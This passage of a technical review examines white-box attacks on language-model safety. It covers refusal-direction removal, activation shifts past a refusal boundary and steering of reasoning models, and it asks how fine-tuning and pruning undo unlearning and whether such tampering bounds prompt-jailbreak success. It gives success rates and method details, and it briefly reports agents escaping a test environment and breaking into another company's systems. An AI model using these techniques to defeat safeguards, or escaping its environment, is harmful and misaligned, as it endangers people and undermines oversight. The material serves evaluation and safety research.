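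Piras and colleagues aim for a score of −m instead, where m is a chosen margin:

x′ = x − (φ(x) + m) w.

With m = 3 in the example, the edit subtracts 8u and gives (2.2, −5.4), which has a score of −3 and a predicted refusal probability of 4.7%. These probabilities come from the classifier, which is only a proxy for the model, so a useful margin m has to be found by experiment.

The researchers trained a separate classifier at each layer. They then ran 500 to 700 trials per model to find the block of layers and the margins that produced the most harmful answers on a validation set. One version of the attack repositions every token's activation. The other computes a shift once, at the end of the prompt, and adds it to every activation. The table gives success rates on HarmBench for both versions, for removal of one direction, for an earlier method that removes several directions, and for two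 prompt attacks. (SAA combines a fixed prompt template with a search for extra tokens.)

| Model | One direction removed | Several removed | Past boundary, every token | Past boundary, one shift | GCG | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.8% | 59.1% | 87.4% | 95.0% | 32.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 92.5% | 1.9% | 91.2% |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 8.8% | 25.8% | 80.5% | 83.0% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
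| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.6% | 77.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% | 9.4% | 47.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 81.8% | 82.4% | 87.4% | 91.8% | 81.8% | 90.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 81.8% | 80.5% | 85.5% | 91.2% | 25.2% | 81.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 35.8% | 22.0% | 95.6% | 98.1% | 0.6% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 87.4% | 82.4% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 29.6% | 89.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 64.2% | 80.5% | 85.5% | 86.2% | 48.4% | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.6% | 52.2% | 86.8% | 95.6% | – | – |
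| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 57.2% | 78.6% | 84.9% | 86.8% | – | – |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 3.3% | 10.1% | 92.5% | 97.5% | – | – |
| Phi-4 15B | 0.6% | 57.2% | 75.5% | 78.6% | – | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.7% | 53.5% | 95.6% | 100.0% | – | – |
| Ministral 3 14B | 96.2% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 99.4% | – | – |

Averaged over the 15 models, removing one direction succeeded on 47% of requests, and a single shift past the boundary succeeded on 92%. Piras and colleagues ran the two prompt attacks only on the first nine models. One of these attacks, SAA, beat removing one direction on six of the nine and tied on a seventh, so removing one direction was a poor conservative estimate of vulnerability. The single shift beat both prompt attacks on all nine. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, it led SAA by only about 1.3 percentage points, or two requests out of 159, and a somewhat better prompt attack could reverse that.

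Some of the gap may come from the test setup. The table gives 1.8% for removing one direction from Llama 2 7B. For the same method and benchmark, Arditi and colleagues reported 22.6% with the system prompt and 79.9% without it. Using the 79.9% figure reduces the single shift's advantage on this model from 93 points to 15.

More tuning could also explain part of the gain, because Piras and colleagues chose the new attack's settings over hundreds of trials. They checked this on four models by tuning the older methods with the same validation set and judge. Removing one direction still had an average success rate of 68%, compared with 91% for the single shift. Their own attack became less successful when they set its margin to zero and tuned the other settings, which supports their explanation more directly.

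Too large a margin can damage the model. On Llama 2 7B, using the margin that suited the single shift in the version that repositions every token reduced the attack's success rate from 87.4% to 28.3%, and accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 58.2% to 28.8%. Even the tuned attack makes some models less capable. It lowered gpt-oss-20b's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 84.6% to 72.5%, so its harmful answers may be less competent than the unedited model's would be.

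The attack also transferred only partly to requests unlike those used for tuning. On 13 models, the single shift averaged 92% on a set of English requests that included role-play and indirect wording, but 54% on harmful requests in Italian and 52% in Chinese.

### Choosing the zero point

Removing the direction sets the component along u to zero, as if zero were neutral. Nothing in a model guarantees that harmless requests lie there, and in the example they average −2. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, studied the consequences at the very last layer, where they could calculate the edit's effect exactly. There, removal adds a fixed set of numbers to the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary, multiplied by the cosine between the activation and u. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

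On Llama 3.2 3B, the average cosine between the activations and the refusal direction was 0.32 for harmful requests and −0.28 for harmless ones, so the edit disturbed ordinary answers almost as strongly as refusals. Dang and Ngo corrected the direction by subtracting its overlap with the average harmless activation, which changed the cosines to 0.58 and 0.00, respectively. Attack success rose from 10% to 57%, and the share of harmless answers that the edit changed fell from 44% to 26%. On Gemma 2 9B, the usual edit made half of the outputs degenerate into repetition, and the correction reduced this to 1%.

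These figures show that a low success rate can come from a badly chosen zero point, but not how much the correction would help Arditi and colleagues' method, because that method edits every layer. The choice of judge can also distort results. Two widely used safety judges scored the collapsed text in opposite directions, and this alone created a spurious difference of 46 points.

### Harmfulness and the many kinds of refusal

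The requests used to find the direction differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model refuses them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated these differences using requests that three models had handled wrongly. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for harmful requests that a model had answered resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had answered. The activations therefore mainly reflect harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second. On Llama 2, the directions computed at the two positions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

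Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects by asking the models whether a request could cause harm and having them answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

They then examined jailbreaks and found that adversarial suffixes and role-play templates usually lowered the refusal signal, often while the harmfulness signal stayed high, but some persuasive rewordings lowered the harmfulness signal too. Removing the refusal direction is more like using a suffix or template than one of these rewordings. If the harmfulness signal also affects the answer in other ways, for example by making it vaguer, the edit leaves that effect in place, while such a rewording may weaken it.

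Refusal may have more than one direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from refusing hate speech to refusing questions with missing information. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them raised refusal of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way, and they differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

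The choice of direction mattered far more for removal. On Gemma 2 9B, no direction computed from a single category reversed more than 14% of refusals, while a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81%. The corresponding figures were 39% and 70% for Llama 3 8B, and 74% and 87% for Qwen 7B. The test requests also came from all 11 categories, which favoured the mixture. These results are a reason to use a more varied sample of requests. They don't establish that an attacker must remove several directions, because the mixed direction is still only one direction. In the table from Piras and colleagues, removing several directions beat removing one on ten models and did worse on five.

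*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) offers some support for the simpler view that refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% and caused no refusals of harmless ones. Mistaken refusals of legitimate tasks, such as translating a sentence about violence, varied by task and took more dimensions to describe.

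### When refusal disappears without a harmful answer

As with embedding attacks, a model that has stopped refusing may still not give a harmful answer. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B along a direction for a compliant personality, which was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine −0.18). Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but 56% of the outputs were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, and the StrongREJECT judge counted only 7% as successful attacks. The model would look almost completely jailbroken if judged by refusals alone and largely safe if judged by the StrongREJECT rate alone.

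Other studies found intermediate outcomes. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports on a set of Gemma 2 9B outputs that were all formal refusals. After one component of the refusal direction was removed, 75% of the outputs were refusals, 15% were deflections and 10% were neither. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in one model and none in another.

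Adding and removing the refusal direction are not exact opposites. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) describes adding it to Qwen 2.5 7B. A strength of 0.5 stopped the model from answering at all, but explicit refusals reached 84% only at a strength of 2. Between those strengths, many outputs were neither answers nor clear refusals.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how the chain of thought affects steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They subtracted a multiple of the refusal direction from the activations at one layer and varied what happened to the chain of thought.

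| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0% |
| Original, kept fixed | Direction from end of instruction | 39% |
| Original, kept fixed | Direction from end of reasoning | 43% |
| None | Direction from end of instruction | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Direction from end of instruction | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | None | 48% |

Steering is less effective when the reasoning the model wrote beforehand stays in the context. Deleting that reasoning raised compliance from 39% to 70%, and letting the model write new reasoning under steering raised it to 94%. With the new reasoning kept, compliance was still 48% after the steering stopped, so the text itself accounted for part of the effect.

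An evaluator who saved the reasoning once and steered only the final answer would therefore report 39%, even though the same direction can bring the model to 94%. Yang and colleagues tested only one model and did not establish which parts of the reasoning caused the change. Matching stock phrases identified only 36% of refusals in a hand-labelled sample, so they used a safety classifier, which identified 84%.

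### Why a first attempt can understate the result

For gpt-oss-20b, removing one direction gave a success rate of 0.6%, removing several gave 52.2%, and a tuned shift past the boundary gave 95.6%. The model's safety training was the same throughout, so the low first result reflected a weak edit. An evaluator with only that method would have wrongly concluded that the model was almost immune. Even the 95.6% rate is only a lower bound on the model's worst-case vulnerability.

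Fixed methods also make it hard to judge progress in safety training. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared older and newer models in five pairs, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Young tuned each method over 100 trials and limited how far it could change the model's predictions on harmless requests. After direction-based editing, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older model's. With a method that optimises the weight matrices without using a refusal direction, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher.

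Gemma 4 31B refused more often after editing with the basic method than before. Young concludes that resistance depended on the pair of models, the method and the search budget, not on a model's age alone. The refusals that remain after such a test depend partly on when the search stopped.

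## The view that tampering gives a cautious estimate of jailbreak success

A single white-box attack can leave a vulnerable model looking almost immune, as the 0.6% result on gpt-oss-20b shows. To avoid this, Che and colleagues run several kinds of tampering, including changes to the weights, and take the highest result as a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve. They support this with an experiment that compared tampering and prompt attacks on 74 versions of one model, but they don't prove that prompts can't do better.

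### Why prompt searches miss failures

Researchers doubted prompt searches before this experiment. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried two leading text attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, an open chat model with safety training. Each attack could choose 30 tokens and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase. ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%. On their own, these rates could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

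The researchers therefore built tests with known solutions, using the small model GPT-2. They took pieces of text that nearly always lead to the same next token, such as "Barack", which GPT-2 continues with "Obama". They then placed up to a million openings before each piece and looked for one that made GPT-2 produce a rare token instead. For example, an opening that contains an unclosed bracket can make the model close it after "Barack". Each rare token became a target that at least one opening was known to produce. ARCA found a working opening in 11.1% of the tests and GBDA in 3.1%. When the attacks could choose ten times as many tokens, their success rates rose to only 30.6% and 9.5%. Their failure on Vicuna was therefore very weak evidence that Vicuna was safe.

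Carlini and colleagues also attacked four models that accept images. An image reaches the language model as vectors that an attacker can adjust in tiny steps, so gradient descent works much as it does in an embedding attack. The image attacks succeeded every time. The researchers conjectured from the two results that a better text attack would also break text-only models. A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG, the suffix search described earlier, and supported the conjecture.

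Later defences have fared similarly. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) compares prompt attacks on hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, with up to 512 samples per request. On the version with circuit breakers, a form of GCG succeeded on 3% of requests, so a tester who had only GCG would have judged the model nearly unbreakable. PAIR succeeded on 30%, and an attack called IHO succeeded on all of them. On a version hardened by latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well under latent attacks, GCG and PAIR each succeeded on 47% of requests and IHO again succeeded on all of them.

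Casper and colleagues made the same complaint about audits in general. Auditors with black-box access have to guess which inputs matter, and they miss failures that ordinary test questions don't trigger. Many successful black-box attacks were also derived from white-box ones. Attackers have used gradients on an open model to find prompts that also worked on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

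Casper and colleagues argue for latent attacks on the grounds that a model's inner layers represent concepts more abstractly than its input does. One change to an activation may therefore have the same effect as many different prompts that a tester would otherwise have to find one by one. They cite studies of vision models in which robustness to latent attacks went together with robustness to input attacks. This evidence is suggestive at best for language models, because an attacker can change an image by any small amount but can change text only by swapping one token for another.

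*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) gives a cleaner illustration, because the experimenters planted the secret themselves. Their models show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. The worst-case prompt therefore unlocks these abilities, but a tester who doesn't know the password is unlikely to find it by searching. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the abilities back, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. Tampering thus revealed abilities that a prompt could unlock but a prompt search would probably miss. Che and colleagues want it to do the same for jailbreaks.

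### The stress-test argument

Che and colleagues propose testing language models under attacks more powerful than their users can mount, just as engineers design buildings to bear loads several times heavier than those expected in use. If a model still behaves well when testers can change its activations and weights, we can be more confident that it will behave well for users who can only prompt it. This argument applies to models whose weights stay on the developer's servers. It isn't needed for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can tamper with it.

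The building analogy assumes that the loads differ only in size. A beam that bears three tonnes will also bear one, but fine-tuning and prompting are different kinds of stress. Using fine-tuning to estimate resistance to prompts is more like testing a roof in high wind to learn how much snow it can hold. The containment argument solves this problem for an unrestricted embedding attack, but not for a short fine-tuning run. Experiments are needed to determine whether models that withstand fine-tuning also withstand prompts.

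Even if they do, the principle is most useful when a model resists strong tampering, since that would be good evidence that it also resists jailbreak prompts. Nearly every model that Che and colleagues tested failed, which leaves open whether a prompt could cause the same failure.

### Changing the weights

Full fine-tuning runs gradient descent on chosen text and adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is cheaper. It leaves each large matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

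W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so LoRA trains only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. However, the LoRA update can change the matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions.

The content of the training text also matters. Che and colleagues ran full and LoRA fine-tuning on biology papers from the hazardous and non-hazardous parts of the WMDP collection. They also ran a "benign" LoRA attack on WikiText, which is general encyclopedia text. If biology knowledge comes back after training on WikiText, it is very unlikely to have come from the training text.

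Pruning doesn't use a target. Che and colleagues removed 15% of the weights with a method called Wanda, which gives each weight an importance score, roughly its size multiplied by the typical size of its input, and sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. A weight of 0.5 on an input of typical size 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of typical size 2 scores 0.2, so the larger weight is removed first. Developers usually prune a model to make it cheaper to run, but pruning can also disturb a safeguard. According to an earlier account that O'Brien and colleagues quote, fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over the abilities a model already has. If so, pruning could expose those abilities by damaging the wrapper.

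### The unlearning benchmark

The main experiment tests unlearning rather than refusal. Che and colleagues used eight methods to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to forget hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints, or intermediate versions, from each training run. Adding one model that another group had published gave them 65 models.

They then attacked every model in eleven ways. The five prompt attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, PAIR and a handwritten introduction. The six tampering attacks were an embedding attack, a latent attack, pruning, benign LoRA, LoRA on biology papers and full fine-tuning on biology papers. They measured each attack's success by how much it raised the model's score on WMDP-Bio, the four-choice biology test.

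A model that has forgotten everything would pass as a success on WMDP-Bio alone, so the researchers computed an unlearning score that also penalises general damage:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio − 0.25).

General ability is a weighted average of MT-Bench, which counts for half, and the question sets MMLU and AGIEval, which count for a quarter each. MT-Bench uses long written answers, so it registers a loss of fluency. Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, cut accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability from 0.6525 to 0.6425, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. A score of 1 would mean that accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell to the level of guessing with no loss of general ability.

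The table gives the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score for each method.

| Method | What the training does | WMDP-Bio, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | Makes predictions worse on biology text only | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | Disturbs activations on biology text | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
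| RMU with latent attacks | Same, under latent attack during training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | Pushes biology activations towards noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | Imitates a model without the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | Turns biology activations in unrelated directions | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
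| PB&J | Removes directions that biology answers depend on | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

Prompt attacks raised the scores of the unlearned models by 1 to 14 percentage points. The best tampering attack raised them by 31 to 47 points, except on TAR. TAR's resistance is worth little because the model scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.78 for the original model, and often failed to write fluent text.

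Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and none of the prompt attacks raised an unlearned model in the table above that, so some of the smaller gains may not reflect knowledge of biology. Tampering raised scores above 46% for seven of the eight methods. This is much better evidence of recovered knowledge, although part of the rise could still come from test-taking skill.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompts

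For the cautious estimate, Che and colleagues took the better of two fine-tuning attacks, one LoRA and one full, on each model. Its success matched or exceeded that of the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. (The paper's list of contributions states this backwards, as an over-estimate of a model's robustness. What fine-tuning over-estimated was the success of prompt attacks, so it made the models look less robust.)

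The comparison could have favoured tampering if the researchers had chosen prompt attacks they knew to be weak. As a check, team members from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a private prompt attack whose workings the rest of the team did not know. Fine-tuning matched or exceeded it on 60 of the 65 models. The estimate therefore held in 92% of cases against a new attack, compared with 98% against familiar ones. The lower figure is more relevant to future attackers, because they will also use new attacks.

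The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would. Sixty-four of them are checkpoints from eight training runs, and neighbouring checkpoints from one run are likely to respond to an attack in similar ways. For this reason, Che and colleagues do not use their p-values as formal tests.

A deeper problem is that a prompt attack can miss nearly nine in ten solutions known to exist, as Carlini and colleagues showed. This is a good reason to look beyond prompts, but it also means that a white-box result that beats a prompt attack may still fall short of what the worst prompt could achieve.

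Che and colleagues made the prompt attacks weaker than they might have been by requiring each to work across many questions. PAIR, for instance, normally tailors a prompt to one request, but here it had to produce a single suffix for all requests. The requirement applied to tampering as well, but the experiment doesn't show that universal fine-tuning would outperform prompts tailored to single requests. The researchers also tried translation and prompts with many worked examples, and left both out because they consistently failed.

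Where the tampering estimate is cautious, it is often very loose. For representation rerouting, prompts added 2 points and tampering added 40. An evaluator could have obtained a similar estimate without any attack by assuming that the unlearning had done nothing and using the original model's 70%. For six of the eight methods, the best tampering result is within six points of that figure. The tampering estimate also hides differences that the prompt attacks revealed, such as the 38% they reached on the ELM model against 28% on the rerouted one. The test would be worth running if it identified a model on which tampering failed too, but the only candidate here, TAR, was barely usable.

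### How far the attacks move together

Another argument for this view is that tampering and prompting seem to exploit related weaknesses. Che and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the models' results on eleven attacks. This method finds a few weighted combinations of the results that preserve most of the differences between models. They gave models with higher unlearning scores more weight so that failed attempts at unlearning would not dominate. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation.

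The three combinations preserve 89% partly because the prompt attacks are similar, with success rates that correlated with one another at between 0.78 and 0.97. If the eleven attacks exploited unrelated flaws, three combinations would preserve much less. Tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations. The first combination mainly separated LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks, so the attacks that supply the cautious estimate were the least like the prompt attacks.

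The attacks whose success correlated most closely with that of prompts across models were different ones: the embedding and latent attacks, pruning and benign fine-tuning. Grouping the attacks by similarity even placed pruning and benign fine-tuning with the prompt attacks that use no gradients. Correlations with the UK institute's private attack were weaker, but those for pruning and benign fine-tuning persisted. An evaluator who wants to know which of two models is easier to break, as Beyer and colleagues do, would therefore choose a different kind of tampering from one who wants a figure that prompts seldom exceed.

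Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering adds anything for an evaluator who already has several prompt attacks. They used linear regression to predict the best result of any prompt attack on a model from the results of a few other attacks. Each time, they held out one prompt attack and all the models from one unlearning method. The main text reports a correlation of 0.77 for the best set of four prompt attacks and 0.83 for the best set of four drawn from all attacks. The appendix reports a gain of 0.05 to 0.1 in R², the share of variation explained.

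The gain is modest, and some of it comes from the search procedure itself. A search over all attacks includes every set of predictors available when searching prompt attacks alone, so its best score cannot be lower. With one of the six prompt attacks held out, there are 5 ways to choose four predictors from the other five, but 330 ways once the six tampering attacks are added. The best of 330 sets will tend to look better than the best of 5 even if tampering adds nothing. Che and colleagues argue that the experiment understates the benefit, because the two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, are unusually similar (correlation 0.88), and a truly new attack would be harder to predict from old prompt attacks. Both points are fair, and the experiment cannot show which matters more. Tampering brought no consistent gain in predicting the average success of prompt attacks.

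Prediction also weakened when the subject of the test changed. Scores on the UK institute's own test of hazardous biology had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on WMDP-Bio. After the researchers removed the part of the institute's scores that WMDP-Bio could explain, the remainder was only weakly related to the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio. They conclude that tampering can help predict the success of new attacks on the same task without helping to predict results on new tasks.

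### The nine models trained to refuse

The study's unlearning experiments bear only indirectly on jailbreaks, because they test whether knowledge was removed, not whether a refusal can be defeated. A much smaller part of the study bears directly on jailbreaks. For that part, Che and colleagues used nine versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, eight that refuse harmful requests and one that its maker had trained to comply with anything. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT.

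The better of two fine-tuning attacks beat the best of five prompt attacks on all eight models that refuse. The ninth model had no refusal to remove. Three combinations explained 96% of the variation between attacks, which is unsurprising with nine models. Tampering showed no clear correlation with the five prompt attacks, but nine models are too few to tell whether one exists.

They then tested Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. Its results correlated with those of tampering, but the tampering attacks, which used a single turn, generally did no better than Cascade. Tampering therefore didn't give a cautious estimate for the strongest prompt attack in the study. Giving the fine-tuned models the same number of turns would be a fairer test, and might make the estimate cautious again.

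Two of the eight models use circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, the defences that IHO later defeated on every request. The published comparison measured fine-tuning against five prompt attacks. Two of them, GCG and PAIR, did far worse than IHO on models with those defences. Fine-tuning may outperform IHO too, but the comparison does not include IHO. For refusal, then, the evidence that tampering gives a cautious estimate comes from eight related models and a set of prompt attacks that testers have since surpassed.

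### Recovering knowledge or teaching it

Critics can object that fine-tuning on biology papers teaches the model biology. If so, a higher score afterwards would reflect knowledge the attacker added rather than knowledge the model kept after unlearning. The estimate would still be cautious, since added knowledge can only raise it, but it would be less relevant to jailbreaks that use only prompts.

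The Che study's best evidence that tampering can restore suppressed knowledge, rather than teach it, comes from its shortest attack, a single gradient step on 64 excerpts from non-hazardous biology papers. This step raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. Each excerpt had at most 512 tokens, so the model trained on at most about 33,000 tokens. One small update on such text could hardly teach the answers to hundreds of specialised questions, so it much more likely disrupted whatever was suppressing them.

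Longer runs recovered more. For every method that left the model usable, at least one fine-tuning attack recovered over 30 points. The paper says all its fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but its list of settings includes four runs of 25 or 50 steps on 400 examples. Some of those runs used hazardous papers and could have taught the model a little, so they are weaker evidence against the objection than the single step is.

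O'Brien and colleagues provide a useful control. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology, so the models had little of the knowledge to recover. These models resisted fine-tuning on hazardous papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than 9,000 times as much text as the single step used. Fine-tuning on WikiText left their biology scores unchanged, but the same training quickly restored the scores of a model that had learned the material and then undergone circuit breaking. The comparison with Llama 3 8B is indirect, because it is a more capable model and might learn faster, but the difference in the amount of text is very large.

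Latent attacks did less well on this control. They raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly high, but not when the models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks raised scores through general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Che and colleagues fitted their latent and embedding attacks to 64 multiple-choice questions, so some of the gains they reported may have the same cause.

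The most direct test of the objection comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether an organisation began in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer only if

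I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the final weights would show no predictable difference if the answer had been the other one.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. They have a model unlearn a large set of unrelated facts, retrain it on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Because the facts are unrelated, learning some should not help with the others. They then compute

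recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events and a version of the WMDP questions with overlaps removed. To check the method, the researchers retrained a model on birthdays of invented people, which it had never seen, and tested it on other birthdays from the same set. The best accuracy was 31.2%, not far above the 25% from guessing, so retraining had not taught the model the missing facts.

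The result was different when the researchers used fine-tuning to teach a model the birthdays before unlearning them. Two of the three unlearning methods then had recovery rates below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added this way is shallower and easier to erase, and they warn that tests based on it may make unlearning look more effective than it is. In any case, a low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the knowledge was gone, because unlearning might hide each fact separately, so that exposing some leaves the rest hidden.

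Newer work also finds that unlearning after pretraining is easy to reverse. None of the methods tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) withstood fine-tuning, although the paper's own method held up best against fine-tuning on WikiText. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that no well-known method prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates. That attack trained directly on hazardous material, so its success is weaker evidence about what knowledge the model had retained. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) instead tried suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. To catch up with an ordinary model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model pretrained on filtered data.

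### Evidence beyond Llama 3 8B

These findings strengthen the claim that fine-tuning brings out what a model already contains. They don't show that fine-tuning outperforms the best prompt on other models, and no independent group appears to have repeated the 64-of-65 comparison. Hossain and colleagues confirm that tampering works on 21 models from several families, but not that it outperforms the best prompt.

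*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this view. It studied closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that customers could fine-tune through commercial services. Murphy and colleagues tried a set of jailbreak prompts on the unmodified models, then fine-tuned the models to respond to the same prompts. The prompts alone had limited success, while the strongest kind of fine-tuning brought nearly every model close to the maximum StrongREJECT score. Prompts that worked better alone also tended to work better after fine-tuning, which fits the idea of a shared weakness, though Murphy and colleagues caution that this correlation rests on few data points. The study also compared fine-tuning with only a handful of prompts and did not search for the best one.

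Their results also show that the score depends on the choice of fine-tuning. Training GPT-4o on plain harmful examples gave a StrongREJECT score of about 0.35, while a small variation on that training gave 0.7 or more. An evaluator who tried only the first method would have mistaken 0.35 for a cautious estimate.

### Use in safety cases and audits

Che and colleagues want developers to use tampering results in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Published proposals for guarding against misuse still rely on other evidence. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a red team attacks the system and records how many harmful requests its members get answered as they spend more time. The developer then adjusts and extrapolates the resulting curves. A fine-tuning score would not fit easily into that argument,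 because it doesn't show how many hours an attacker who can only write prompts would need to get harmful requests answered.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is closer to the stress-test idea. It recommends giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser safeguard settings, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might invest. The ability to change activations or weights would be a much larger advantage of the same kind. No published safety case appears to rely on that advantage yet.

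Outside auditors can run such tests only if the developer gives them access. Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors remote access that keeps them from copying the weights, or letting them work on site under contracts like those of financial auditors. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.

One disadvantage of white-box results is that a successful fine-tuning run shows the behaviour of a model that the developer never offered to anyone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, and points out that black-box results faithfully reflect how the system behaves in practice. An audit that aims to find real jailbreaks still needs to test prompts, even if it also uses tampering, because users could reproduce the prompts that succeed.

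In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much deeper access helps with three other audit tasks. It helped most with detecting manipulated evidence. For detecting lies by language models, the first level of access to the hidden layers brought most of the benefit, and deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. For estimating unfairness, more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access did. They did not test jailbreaks, so the value of each level of access for a worst-case estimate remains unmeasured.

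Auditors seldom get to choose how much access they have to a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that developers often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals as highly limited. Access has stayed limited even after serious incidents. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not send even a text query to the main model involved.

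## The view that white-box success does not reveal weakness to prompts

An auditor with full access can nearly always make a model misbehave, but a user may not be able to get the same behaviour with a prompt. Mishra and colleagues argue that making a model misbehave by changing its activations is no evidence that a prompt could do the same. They study steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations as the model runs, for example to subtract the refusal direction. They base their argument on a proof that steering puts a model into states that no text could produce.

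### Why steering misses every prompt

A state is prompt-reachable if some real text would produce it in the unmodified model. Because the set of allowed prompts is finite, only finitely many states are prompt-reachable. But an activation consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that can each vary continuously, so the prompt-reachable states are isolated points in the space of possible activations.

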